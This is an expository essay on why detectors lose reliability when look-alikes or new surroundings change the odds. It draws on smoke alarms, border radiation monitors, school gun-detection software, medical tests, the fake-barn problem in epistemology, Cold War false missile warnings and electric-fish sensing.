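# How reliable detectors are when they respond to look-alikes outside the conditions they were built for

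## What a detector's reliability consists of

A detector is any mechanism, evolved or trained, that responds when its input has certain features. Sharks find buried prey by the weak electric fields that living bodies give off. Smoke alarms find fires, and image classifiers find tumours in scans. Each responds to a feature that usually accompanies its target, but in other surroundings that feature may appear without the target. Physicians, students of animal behaviour, psychologists of perception and machine-learning researchers have all studied how reliable detectors are in such cases, but they describe the problem in different terms.

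A smoke alarm's target, the thing it is meant to detect, is a fire. Its cue, the feature of the input it responds to, is a cloud of fine particles in the air. Frying bacon also gives off such a cloud, which makes it a look-alike, a non-target that carries the cue. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heated a pan of bacon beneath a row of 12 alarms and timed each one. Amy Mensch, who led the work, said that modern alarms are very good at detecting fires but have trouble with kitchens because "cooking is almost a fire".

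A smoke alarm can respond to cooking much as it does to a fire. Cleary (2004), in *Residential Nuisance Source Characteristics for Smoke Alarm Testing*, recorded what reached the sensors during cooking, smoking and candle burning. Whether an alarm sounded depended on the properties and concentration of the airborne particles, the alarm's position relative to their source, and the air flow between the two. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried several types of alarm in people's homes, and cooking set off every type when it was too close to the source. The homes were not a statistical sample, so we can't use the study to estimate how often this happens nationwide. But it does show that an alarm that is reliable in a hallway can give false alarms beside a stove.

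### Three rates and a rule that connects them

A detector's hit rate is the share of targets it responds to, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets it responds to. Its positive predictive value is the share of its responses that are to targets. Medical researchers call the hit rate "sensitivity", and instead of the false-alarm rate they report "specificity", which is one minus that rate.

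Hit rates and false-alarm rates start from what is there and give the chance of a response. Somebody who has just heard the alarm needs the reverse, the chance that the target is there given the response, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Let *p* be the share of targets among all the things that reach the detector, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

positive predictive value = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

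The rule is shorter when written in terms of odds. The odds that a response is right equal the odds of a target beforehand, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *h*/*f*, which physicians call the positive likelihood ratio.

The share *p* depends on the surroundings, not the detector. The rate *f* depends on both, because a detector may respond to nearly all non-targets of one kind and almost none of another. If look-alikes make up a share *q* of the non-targets, and the detector responds to look-alikes at rate *a* and to other non-targets at rate *b*, then *f* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. The detector's construction fixes *a* and *b*, while the place where it works fixes *q*. The environment therefore affects reliability only through how often targets, look-alikes and other things occur there.

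Radiation monitors at borders come close to being a measured example. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* (Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, 2003) describes the large sensors that vehicles pass through when entering the United States, and distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. Some come from random fluctuation in the natural background. With the threshold at three standard deviations, the paper puts the chance of such an alarm below 0.1% per vehicle (the exact figure for a normal distribution is nearer 0.13%). Others come from harmless radioactive sources, such as naturally radioactive cargo, medical isotopes in a passenger's body and legal shipments of isotopes. Engineers call these nuisance alarms, and in cargo surveys they outnumber the random kind. The mix of sources varies with the port and the vehicle. A car is more likely to set off the monitor through a medical isotope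 than through its load, because it cannot carry enough mildly radioactive material to cross the threshold, whereas a truck can carry tons of it.

### An invented example

A hypothetical detector responds to 95% of targets, 95% of look-alikes and 0.1% of everything else. In its home environment, the conditions in which it evolved or for which people trained and tested it, it encounters 100 targets and 1,000 other things in a given period, but only one look-alike every ten periods. In an average period, it responds correctly to 95 targets and gives about 0.1 false alarms to look-alikes and 1 to other things. About 99% of its responses are therefore correct.

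If the detector is moved to a place with the same 100 targets and 1,000 other things, but with 1,000 look-alikes, it still gives 95 correct responses and 1 false alarm to the other things. It also gives 950 false alarms to look-alikes. Only 95 of its 1,046 responses are right, or 9%, though the detector hasn't changed.

Removing noise from the detector would not help. Even if it responded to everything that carries the cue and to nothing else, it would respond to 100 targets and 1,000 look-alikes in the second environment, so its predictive value would still be 9% (100 out of 1,100). In general, a detector that is equally likely to respond to a target or a look-alike cannot have a predictive value above *T*/(*T* + *L*), where *T* and *L* are the numbers of each that it encounters. When look-alikes are as common as targets, at least half of its responses are wrong. The only ways to do better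 are to measure something else that distinguishes the two or to use the detector where look-alikes are rare.

### Three ways for reliability to fall

A flood of look-alikes is one of three changes that can spoil a detector. Targets may also become rarer, or the cue may stop going with the target. The table applies each change separately to the invented detector at home. (Machine learning has formal names for such changes, which come later, with the research on training data.)

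| Invented environment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 95% | 0.11% | 99% |
| Targets rarer: 1 in place of 100 | 95% | 0.11% | 46% |
| Look-alikes commoner: 1,000 in place of 0.1 | 95% | 48% | 9% |
| Cue missing from 90 of the 100 targets | 10% | 0.11% | 90% |

When targets become rarer, a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but a larger share of its responses are false alarms. Gun detection in schools is an extreme case of rarity. Baltimore County's schools use software from the company Omnilert to check images from 9,500 cameras and alert staff to possible guns. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported in November 2025 on a state inspector general's review of the system. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to alert the police. That percentage is not quite a predictive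 value, since an alert to a guard's holstered pistol would be correct but need no police. Even so, the predictive value seems very low. We can't separate the effect of guns being rare from the effect of similar-looking objects being common using this figure, because both would produce the same needless alerts.

A detector's false-alarm rate rises when look-alikes become more common, so a user who corrects only for the rarity of the target will underestimate how many alarms are false. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that few markers are specific to one disease, so false positives come from conditions close to the target condition. For example, a blood peptide that rises in heart failure may also rise in kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs. A clinic with many kidney patients will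 therefore see more false alarms for heart failure than one with few.

In a hypothetical case, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One published evaluation compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. By Bayes' rule, a positive result then means a 78% chance of infection. A second evaluation used the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a 50% chance. Both calculations use the same 10% prevalence, so the gap comes from who was in each study. Clearly infected patients and orthopaedic patients are easy to tell apart because few of either have results near the test's cut-off, where mistakes happen.

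Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with higher systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower. If a patient had a one in ten chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to about 30% in the first group and 65% in the second. However, they also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which only about one in three showed a statistically significant link between a test's accuracy and the prevalence of the disease.

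The last row of the table is the most misleading. When most targets lack the cue, the hit rate falls sharply, but most of the remaining responses are still correct. Someone who checked only the alarms would find nine in ten of them correct and might conclude that the detector was working well, even though it missed 90 of every 100 targets.

Neutron counting in border monitors has this weakness. Weapons-grade plutonium emits neutrons and naturally radioactive cargo does not, so excess neutrons are an excellent cue for plutonium. But highly enriched uranium emits hardly any, as Geelhood and colleagues note. A monitor that counted only neutrons would seldom give a false alarm but would miss the uranium, which is one reason the monitors also count gamma rays. In medicine, the cue tends to weaken by degrees. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach biopsies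 for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, lists the severity of a disease and the patient's other illnesses among the factors that change a test's hit rate.

A cue can also fail to reach the detector. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) recounts the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student killed a 16-year-old classmate and then himself. Omnilert's software was running, but according to the company, the student never brandished the gun in view of a camera that used it. The software therefore never received its cue, a gun visible in an image, even though its target was in the building.

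### Alike to the detector, different to us

Things that look nothing alike can set off the same detector. Granite, bananas, ceramic pots and cocoa powder have little in common with a nuclear weapon, but all have triggered radiation monitors at US ports, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). Shipments of cat litter have also triggered them, because the clay in it contains uranium, thorium and radioactive potassium. The sample measured for ORAU's *Cat Litter*, a page from a US university consortium's collection of radioactive objects, contained a few picocuries of each per gram. A sensor that only counts gamma rays can give the same reading for a truckload of cat litter as for a small quantity of bomb material.

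Changing what a detector measures also changes which things are its look-alikes. Operators can reduce nuisance alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more weak sources in every vehicle. (The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the research on animals addresses.) Geelhood and colleagues favoured sorting the gamma rays by energy. Uranium and plutonium emit a larger share of their radiation at low energies than natural materials do, so a monitor that sorts by energy can distinguish plutonium from cat litter even when their total counts are alike, and a truckload of clay largely stops being a look-alike. Medical isotopes are harder to distinguish because they too emit at low energies and sit at a single point, as a smuggled source would, so a patient on the way home from a hospital scan is still a look-alike.

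The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), where Geelhood and colleagues worked, later developed more selective settings for the monitors. According to the laboratory's figures, alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, more than 230,000 fewer a year. Fewer alarms show a gain in reliability only if the hit rate held, since a monitor that is switched off gives no alarms at all. PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) claims that the monitors also became better at detecting threats, as one would hope from a better measure rather than a higher threshold, but this is the developer's own account.

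Engineers know what cue a radiation monitor responds to, but the cue a trained detector uses may be disputed. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County drew their guns on Taki Allen, a Kenwood High School student holding a bag of crisps, after the Omnilert system flagged him. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems in the image had made it look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the system had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly past his fingers near the hip, and not to the bag. The look-alikes to expect are shiny packets in bad light if the company is right, but would include any student holding a phone in a similar position if the inspector general is.

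## Which environment a claim of reliability refers to

The hypothetical detector's responses were 99% correct in its home environment and 9% correct after it moved, so its reliability depends on where it is used. A reliability figure on a product sheet always comes from some environment, even if the sheet doesn't name one. Philosophers of knowledge reached the same conclusion while trying to explain why a person can be right about something and still not know it.

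### A barn among facades

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man called Henry who names what he sees as he drives through the countryside. Henry has excellent eyesight, a full view and enough time to look. He points at a barn and says it is a barn, and most of us would agree that he knows it. Suppose, though, that the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't come across any of them yet, and the building in front of him is real. But if a facade had stood in the same spot, he would have called that a barn too. Goldman expects us to withdraw the claim that Henry knows the building is a barn.

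The argument runs as follows:

1. Henry's belief is true whether or not there are facades elsewhere in the district.
2. His evidence is also the same, because he has neither seen the facades nor heard of them.
3. If a true belief with good evidence were always knowledge, he would know in both versions of the story or in neither.
4. He knows in the version without facades and does not know in the version with them.
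5. Knowledge therefore takes more than truth and good evidence, and what else stands in the district can make the difference.

Step 4 rests on intuition alone, and most of the later dispute is about this step. If we accept it, we must also reject Goldman's earlier theory, which required the fact to cause the belief, because a real barn causes Henry's belief in both versions. He proposes instead that people know something only if they can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which their belief would be false. The facades make the possibility of a mistake relevant, but they do not create it, since someone could have put a facade on that spot even in an ordinary district.

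Another explanation is that Henry doesn't know because learning about the facades would undermine his evidence. Goldman thinks this is too strict a standard. Some fact a person hasn't learned would nearly always undermine their evidence, so hardly anyone would know anything. He admits that his own proposal has a similar gap, since he has to say which alternatives are relevant.

Goldman's account also fits devices, which have no evidence to weigh. He notes that it is tempting to say an electric-eye door "knows" someone is coming. This makes sense if knowing means telling things apart, because the door's mechanism reliably distinguishes a person's presence from their absence. It would be odd to say that the door has good reasons for opening.

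### Which look-alikes count against a response

A detector can be wrong about one kind of thing without casting doubt on its response to another. In Goldman's example, Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and correctly takes it for a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would take a wolf for a dog. It seems absurd to conclude from this that he doesn't know the dachshund is a dog.

Goldman therefore counts only perceptual equivalents, which are situations that would produce the same belief through an experience that matches in every respect that helped cause it. Oscar calls the dachshund a dog because of its long body, small size and droopy ears, so a wolf, which has none of these, is not a perceptual equivalent. But for Sam, Trudy is a perceptual equivalent of her twin, Judy. The twins have differently shaped eyebrows, and Sam's vision registers the difference, but he doesn't use it to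 recognise Judy. Trudy is not a perceptual equivalent of Judy for the twins' mother.

For a detector, a perceptual equivalent is a look-alike for the cue that produced a given response. One false-alarm rate for a whole device can hide large differences between its cues. A truckload of cat litter may trigger a border monitor's gamma-ray alarm, but that is no reason to doubt its neutron alarm.

The position of the detector matters as well. Goldman's description of a situation includes distance, orientation and surrounding conditions such as light. The facades fool people on the road, but someone who walked behind them would see that they have no back wall. Goldman also divides a perceiver into a part that turns stimulation into an internal state and a part that turns that state into a belief. Either part may fail to distinguish a target from a look-alike, and Sam's failure is in the second.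 The same division applies to a camera and its software, so a sharper camera won't help if the software ignores the detail that separates targets from look-alikes.

### How large is the district?

Goldman asks whether Henry's knowledge would be in doubt if the only facades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there but was now gone. On one view he considers, the meaning of "know" contains rules that fix the relevant alternatives for any given circumstances. On another, there are no such rules, and speakers take an alternative seriously when it is likely, when it is close to the actual situation, or when something has just brought it to mind. On this second view, a student who has just been studying Descartes's evil demon may deny knowledge that she would otherwise grant. Goldman is drawn to the second view but officially leaves the question open.

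How reliable Henry is at identifying barns depends heavily on which environment the claim refers to. Suppose his district contains 10 barns and 90 facades, the rest of the county has another 900 barns, and the rest of the country has another 99,000. There are no facades outside the district. Henry calls everything that looks like a barn a barn.

| Area over which we count | Barns | Facades | Share of "barn" judgements that are right |
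|---|---|---|---|
| The road he has driven so far | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| The district | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The county | 910 | 90 | 91% |
| The country | 99,910 | 90 | 99.9% |

All four figures describe the same man with the same eyesight on the same afternoon. We can't determine which figure to use from his eyesight or from the barn.

Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge, before certain philosophical traditions shaped it, perhaps "never offered any stable negative verdict" on the original case. If so, step 4 loses its support, and the case no longer refutes the older theory of knowledge. The table would still hold, because it counts mistakes and doesn't use the word "know".

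### What people say about such cases

Experiments give Gendler and Hawthorne some support. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues surveyed 234 people in public places, including the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and parks in New York City. Each person read about Gerald, who drives through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the townspeople have put up house facades for tourism. He correctly identifies a cow and a surviving house. In some versions he has not yet seen any facades, and in others he has already seen many.

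Participants rated whether Gerald knew he had seen the cow, or whether he knew he had seen the house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers kept the 169 who agreed that Gerald thought he saw the thing in question and that he did see it. These were the mean ratings:

| Version | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has seen no facades | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has seen many facades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

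People were somewhat less willing to grant knowledge of the house, but their average was still above the midpoint of 3. The number of facades Gerald had already met made no detectable difference, but age did. Participants over 30 averaged 5.34 for the cow and 3.64 for the house, while younger ones averaged 4.93 and 4.89. The researchers couldn't rule out that some other factor that varies with age explained this difference, and they note that what a scale's midpoint means is open to dispute. They also knew of no study showing that most philosophers share the verdict that textbooks treat as obvious.

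The story leaves out how many real houses survived, which may matter. Colaço and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment by Wright, in which every barn but one was fake and, in some conditions, only a minority of participants said the character had knowledge. They speculate that people hesitate to say so when a story makes it plain that the character was right by sheer luck. If so, people may respond to the share of fakes in the area even though they don't respond to the number someone has already passed.

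*Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases* reports an experiment in which a man in a story misidentified several fakes before correctly identifying a real object. Participants still tended to say that he knew what it was. The results also indicated that people base such judgements on whether someone has the relevant ability, and that the presence of fakes could keep repeated errors from counting against the person. Perhaps people excuse mistakes that a good fake would cause anyone to make.

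A much larger study did find an effect of luck. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 geopolitical regions, repeating an experiment in which Turri and colleagues had found no difference between ordinary knowledge and a justified belief about a real object among counterfeits. The odds that a participant attributed knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary cases as in the lucky ones. At that ratio, if 60% of participants attributed knowledge in an ordinary case, about 45% would in a lucky one. The effect varied between stories and was smallest in the one that Turri and colleagues had used. There it was about the size they had observed, so their null result may reflect too few participants more than a real absence of the effect.

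Judging by the experiments, step 4 seems to be a tendency that varies between people and stories, which is a weak basis for a theory of knowledge. We can't learn from them how reliable Henry is. Someone who says he knows may be judging his eyesight, while someone who denies it may be judging his chances of being right in this district, and both judgments may be correct.

### The generality problem

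In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this difficulty as a general objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Any act of forming a belief belongs to many types. Henry's belief comes from vision, from looking at a building from a car, and from looking at a building in a district full of facades. Each type has its own success rate, so we cannot use reliabilism to judge whether Henry's belief is justified until we have a way to pick one. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled solution.

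The type can be too broad or too narrow to be useful. If it is simply "vision", every visual belief gets the same rating, however bad the view. If it includes only this one event, its success rate is either 100% or 0%, so calling it reliable just means that the belief was right.

The mechanism is easier to identify in an engineered detector, because its makers can specify the sensor, the software and the threshold. But those specifications don't settle which environment a claim about its reliability refers to. A smoke alarm near a stove can be classed as an alarm in a kitchen, in a home or in a building, and the false-alarm rate is different for each.

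In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed judging a process's reliability by how it performs in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He wanted to explain why the victim of a deceiving demon seems to have justified beliefs, even though vision is unreliable in the demon's world. If we apply the proposal to an alarm that someone moves from the hallway to a spot beside the stove, its rating stays the same, because moving one alarm doesn't change which worlds are normal. That matches our reluctance to call the alarm broken, but it doesn't help a cook who wants to know whether there is a fire. Mistaken beliefs can also distort the rating. Port officials who had never heard that cat litter is radioactive would judge a border monitor by worlds in which it isn't, and would rate the monitor too highly. Goldman later gave up the proposal.

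Ernest Sosa starts from competences, which he treats as dispositions to succeed in suitable conditions. An archer does not lose her skill when a gale blows her arrow off course. Sosa accepts that someone in Henry's position knows in a basic sense, because he is right through his own competence, though he may lack a more reflective kind of knowledge. This seems to me to describe the moved alarm better than the normal-worlds account does. On Sosa's account, the alarm has kept its competence but has left the conditions in which that competence leads to success. This also implies that the owner should move the alarm rather than repair it. The weakness is that somebody must list the suitable conditions in advance, because if they are defined as the conditions in which the alarm works, it is trivially true that the alarm works in them.

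García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, finds the barn case ambiguous about which visual ability we are granting or denying Henry. He concludes that people in such cases have limited knowledge, which he thinks explains the conflicting intuitions. One natural interpretation is that Henry can tell barns from silos and tractors but not from facades. Whether "He can recognise barns" is true then depends on which of these abilities it refers to. A claim that a detector is competent should likewise name the non-targets it can exclude.

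None of these accounts identifies a single correct environment from facts about the detector. Ecological psychologists would look to a species' niche, and some philosophers of biology to the conditions in which a detector acquired its function. In practice, the decision someone has to make usually determines which environment is relevant. A family choosing a kitchen alarm needs its false-alarm rate in kitchens, while a regulator comparing ten models needs them all tested in the same set of rooms. Choosing an environment this way doesn't answer the philosophical question about justified belief.

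### The moon over Greenland and sunlight on clouds

A false warning from the Cold War shows how hard it is to list in advance the conditions a detector is suited to. On 5 October 1960, the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a missile attack after picking up real echoes from the rising moon. Its designers had planned for objects a few thousand kilometres away and had not given it a way to reject echoes from the moon.

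The distances help explain the mistake. The moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar echo from it takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while an echo from a missile 4,500 km away takes 0.03 seconds. A radar that sends pulses in quick succession will have sent many more before the moon's echo arrives. Unless it can match each echo to its pulse, it may treat a very late echo as a prompt one from something much nearer.

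Officers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado had reason to doubt the radar warning because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made a Soviet attack unlikely. No missiles arrived, and the staff traced the echoes to the moon.

The Soviet warning came on 26 September 1983, when satellites that watched for the heat of missile exhaust reported launches from the United States, first one and then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Their designers had tried to avoid this kind of error by having them view the missile fields at a shallow angle, so that an exhaust plume would show against dark space rather than the bright Earth. But they had not planned for a rare alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that sent reflected light into the sensor.

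Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alert as a false alarm. In later interviews he said he had not expected a real attack to start with only five missiles and had distrusted the new system. Ground-based radars showed no missiles, and investigators later worked out how sunlight had contributed.

Goldman's test separates these reasons. If the United States had really launched five missiles, Petrov's argument from their number would still have led him to conclude, wrongly, that the alarm was false. The small number made a false alarm more probable but could not distinguish one from a small attack. The ground radars could, because they measured something other than light, but only after a missile rose above their horizon.

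The two cases also show that "normal conditions" is ambiguous. An alignment like the one in 1983 was rare and could be called abnormal, but the moon rises over Greenland month after month. If "normal" means what usually happens at the site, moonrise was normal and the radar was unreliable from the day it was switched on. Moonrise was abnormal, and the radar worked as intended, only if "normal" means the conditions the designers had in mind. A general deciding whether to believe the warning needed to judge the radar by the conditions at the site, whatever the designers had in mind.

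### Design, training, test and use

"The conditions a detector was built for" can refer to four environments, which may differ:

- The design environment is the set of conditions that the makers had in mind. An evolved detector has no makers, so the nearest equivalent is the surroundings in which natural selection shaped it.
- The training environment is the source of the examples from which a detector learned. A smoke alarm with a fixed threshold has none.
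- The test environment is where somebody measured the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
- The use environment is where the detector is working now.

A published reliability figure applies to the environment in which the detector was tested. The hypothetical doctor's infection test had a higher sensitivity among clinic patients than in the general population. Both figures can be correct, but a family doctor should use the general-population figure, because it was measured in conditions closer to those of a family practice.

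A hypothetical barn classifier is designed for one environment, trained and tested in a second, and used in a third. A county surveyor commissions it to count farm buildings anywhere in the country. Engineers train it on 10,000 roadside photographs from the county and test it on another 1,000 from the same collection, none of which contains a facade. It is then used in Henry's district. A score of 99% on the test photographs would be genuine, but it would not show whether the classifier can exclude facades, because the score would be the same either way. More photographs from the same collection would make the 99% figure more precise but would still not test the classifier on facades.

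Agreement between the environments can also be a matter of luck. Goldman imagines that Sam hits his head and, without noticing, begins to identify Judy only when he sees a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole on the same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, yet Goldman doubts that he knows which is which. He therefore adds a requirement that the tendency to form a belief must have "an appropriate genesis", though he admits that he can't say exactly what that is. Sam would make no mistakes from then on as long as only Judy has the mole. But the origin of his habit matters to someone deciding whether to rely on him next year, because nothing in his experience connected the mole with Judy and nothing would correct him if Trudy developed one too.

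## Perception tuned to an ecological niche

There is more reason to trust an evolved sense than Sam's habit of looking for a mole, because the animals that inherit it descend from others that used it to find food and avoid danger. Its reliability now depends on whether they still live in similar surroundings. A species' niche is the part of the world it lives in, including the regularities its senses rely on. Two species can share a meadow and still have different niches. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (Corris, 2020) gives the example of honeybees, which find pollen using ultraviolet flower patterns that humans can't see.

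Psychologists disagree about how reliably cues indicate their targets, even inside the niche. James Gibson and his followers hold that an animal can often use a cue that is never wrong there. Egon Brunswik thought cues indicate their targets only with some probability.

### Vision as an ill-posed problem

Textbooks often describe vision as an ill-posed problem, which here means one with no unique solution. A three-dimensional scene projects a two-dimensional image into the eye, and the viewer has to work back from the image to the scene, though many different scenes could have produced it. To an eye at ground level, a pole 1 metre tall and 10 metres away fills the same angle as a pole 2 metres tall and 20 metres away, because the ratio of height to distance is the same. A grey wall in bright light can match a white wall in shade, and the Ames room, which is badly distorted, looks rectangular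 through a peephole.

The usual conclusion is that viewers must add prior knowledge about which scenes are likely. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, objects that this leaves the origin of that knowledge unexplained. If an image is useless without knowledge of the world, an animal would need that knowledge before it could see.

The textbook argument that images are ambiguous considers every scene that could logically produce a given image, but an animal meets only the scenes that occur where it lives. Natural selection can favour animals whose nervous systems happen to suit that environment, without the animals first having to learn about it.

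### Gibson's information hypothesis

According to Warren, Gibson held that each property of the environment an animal can perceive has a pattern of stimulation that specifies it. The property may be subtle, and the pattern may be complex, such as a ratio between two measurements or the way an image expands over time.

A pattern specifies a property if it occurs in the niche only when that property is present. A detector that responded to such a pattern would have a positive predictive value of 100% in the niche, because there would be no look-alikes there. Warren allows several patterns to specify one property. This does not make detection less reliable, but one pattern that went with several properties would. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja, in *Ecological Psychology Is Radical Enough*, define specification more strictly, as a lawful one-to-one relation. Taken literally, this definition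 also requires the pattern to occur whenever the property does, so the hit rate would be 100% too.

These laws need to hold only within the niche, and they matter only to animals with the right senses. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues note that patterns in an electric field are information for sharks but not for humans. Whether a shark that bites an electrode has made a mistake is a separate dispute. Stimulation alone does not guarantee information. In a lit room full of dense fog, plenty of light reaches the eye, but it carries no information about the walls and furniture because they no longer structure it.

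The hypothesis covers only properties that animals perceive successfully. Even so, it is hard to refute, because when nobody can find the specifying pattern for a property, a follower of Gibson can always reply that the search hasn't gone on long enough. The evidence therefore has to come from testing predictions that can fail, about particular patterns in particular species.

Warren describes an informal demonstration of why near-perfect cues might matter. In a student project, Michael Kalish trained a simple neural network to catch a ball and varied the correlation between the network's input and where the ball arrived. The number of training rounds it needed began to drop once the correlation passed 0.90, and fell sharply above 0.95. This suggests that a learner can settle quickly on a cue that is almost always right, but it doesn't show that animals need one.

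### How gravity makes a pattern informative

The angle a pole fills at the eye doesn't reveal its height, but gravity keeps most things on the ground, and that makes a second angle useful. Suppose the ground is flat and the viewer's eyes are at height *E*. Let *α* be the angle from the horizon down to the object's base, and *γ* the angle from the horizon up to its top. The object's distance is then *E*/tan *α*, and its top rises above eye level by that distance times tan *γ*. Adding the part below eye level gives the object's height *H*:

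*H*/*E* = (tan *α* + tan *γ*)/tan *α*.

The horizon ratio uses two angles to give an object's height in units of the viewer's eye height, without requiring the object's distance. If the base is 10° below the horizon and the top is 5° above it, the object is about 1.5 eye heights tall, or 2.4 metres for someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground.

A board only 1.2 metres tall, hanging from a wire at half that distance, could fill the same angles, and the viewer's ratio would still come to 1.5. It would look like a taller board standing on the ground. The ratio is reliable only because hanging boards are rare.

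Warren and Suzanne Whang tested whether people use this kind of information. They asked large and small adults whether they could walk through gaps of various widths without turning their shoulders. Both groups switched from "no" to "yes" at a gap about 1.16 times their shoulder width, or 0.29 of their eye height. The researchers then secretly raised a false floor behind the screen that participants looked through. A raised floor reduces the angle from the horizon down to the base of the gap, so a viewer who relies on the ratio of gap width to eye height should judge the gap to be wider than it is.

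Participants did accept narrower gaps. The changeover came at a gap width of 0.29 times their eye height above the false floor, compared with 0.28 times their eye height when the floor was flat. At a ratio of 0.29, a false floor 20 cm high would lower the changeover from 46 cm to 41 cm for someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the real floor.

Flying animals can't use the horizon ratio, but gravity may help bumblebees judge distance. A bee hovering in front of a narrow gap rolls its body to sway from side to side. For small angles, its sideways acceleration equals the roll angle (in radians) times the acceleration due to gravity, so the roll angle and the time since the sway began give its speed. At a given speed, nearer edges move across its view faster. If the bee rolls by 0.1 radians for 0.2 seconds, it reaches about 0.2 metres per second, and an edge straight ahead that shifts at 2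 radians per second must be about 10 cm away.

Bees of all sizes start to turn sideways when a gap is less than about two wingspans across, so they judge gaps relative to their own bodies. Warren infers this particular calculation from the geometry and the swaying, so it is less certain that bees use it. Under weaker gravity, a bee that relied on it would overestimate its own speed and perceive every gap as wider than it was.

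### How an electric fish judges distance

*Gnathonemus petersii*, a fish of muddy rivers and lakes in Central and West Africa, uses a cue that works within its niche and fails outside it. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how it feeds at night on small invertebrates hidden in the riverbed. An organ in its tail gives off electric pulses of less than one volt, and thousands of receptors in its skin register the resulting pattern of voltages. According to Warren, the fish can sense objects up to 12 cm away.

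A nearby object casts an electric "shadow" on the fish's skin. Metal and insect larvae conduct better than water, so they concentrate the current and strengthen the signal on the nearest patch of skin, with a ring of weaker signal around that patch. Stone and plastic have the opposite effect. A plot of signal strength along the body looks like a sombrero, which is upside down for stone and plastic. The fish has no equivalent of a lens, so every shadow is blurred.

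The fish can tell an object's direction from the position of the peak, but distance is harder to judge. A wide shadow may come from a large object or a distant one. A weak peak may come from an object that is distant, small, or made of a material that disturbs the current only slightly. *Electric Imaging through Evolution, a Modeling Study of Commonalities and Differences* includes simulations in which the shadow of a metal sphere with a radius of 1 cm widened and weakened as the sphere moved away. A fish in a river couldn't judge the sphere's distance from either change alone, because it wouldn't know the sphere's size or material.

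Gerhard von der Emde and colleagues found a measure that avoids the problem. Let *a* be the height of the peak and *s* the steepest slope on the side of the curve nearer the head. For most objects, the ratio *s*/*a* depends on distance but hardly on size, shape or material. Distance is proportional to *a*/*s*. The height *a* is like the depth of the shadow at its centre, and the slope *s* is like the sharpness of its edge. A more conductive object raises both, and dividing one by the other cancels the change.

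These invented figures, in arbitrary units, show why the ratio works when the peak alone does not:

| Object | Peak *a* | Slope *s* | *a*/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and near | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Small and near | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Large and twice as far | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The last two objects have equal peaks, but the ratio correctly shows that one is twice as far away as the other. The fish can then use the distance to work out the object's size, which is proportional to the shadow's diameter divided by the distance.

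Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere's shadow has a shallower slope, relative to its peak, than the shadows of other objects at the same distance, so the ratio makes the sphere seem farther away. A metal sphere at 3 cm gives the same ratio as a metal or plastic cube at 4.5 cm.

Von der Emde's group trained fish to swim towards the nearer of two objects, and the ratios closely predicted their choices. When the researchers paired a metal sphere with cubes of various sizes, the fish's distance judgements shifted by 1.5 cm, as predicted. A fish choosing between a sphere at 3 cm and a cube at 4 cm should therefore tend to pick the cube, although the sphere is nearer. This mistake is better evidence that the fish use the ratios than their correct choices are, because several other measures might have led them to the nearer of two ordinary objects, but few would have predicted an error of this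 size with a sphere.

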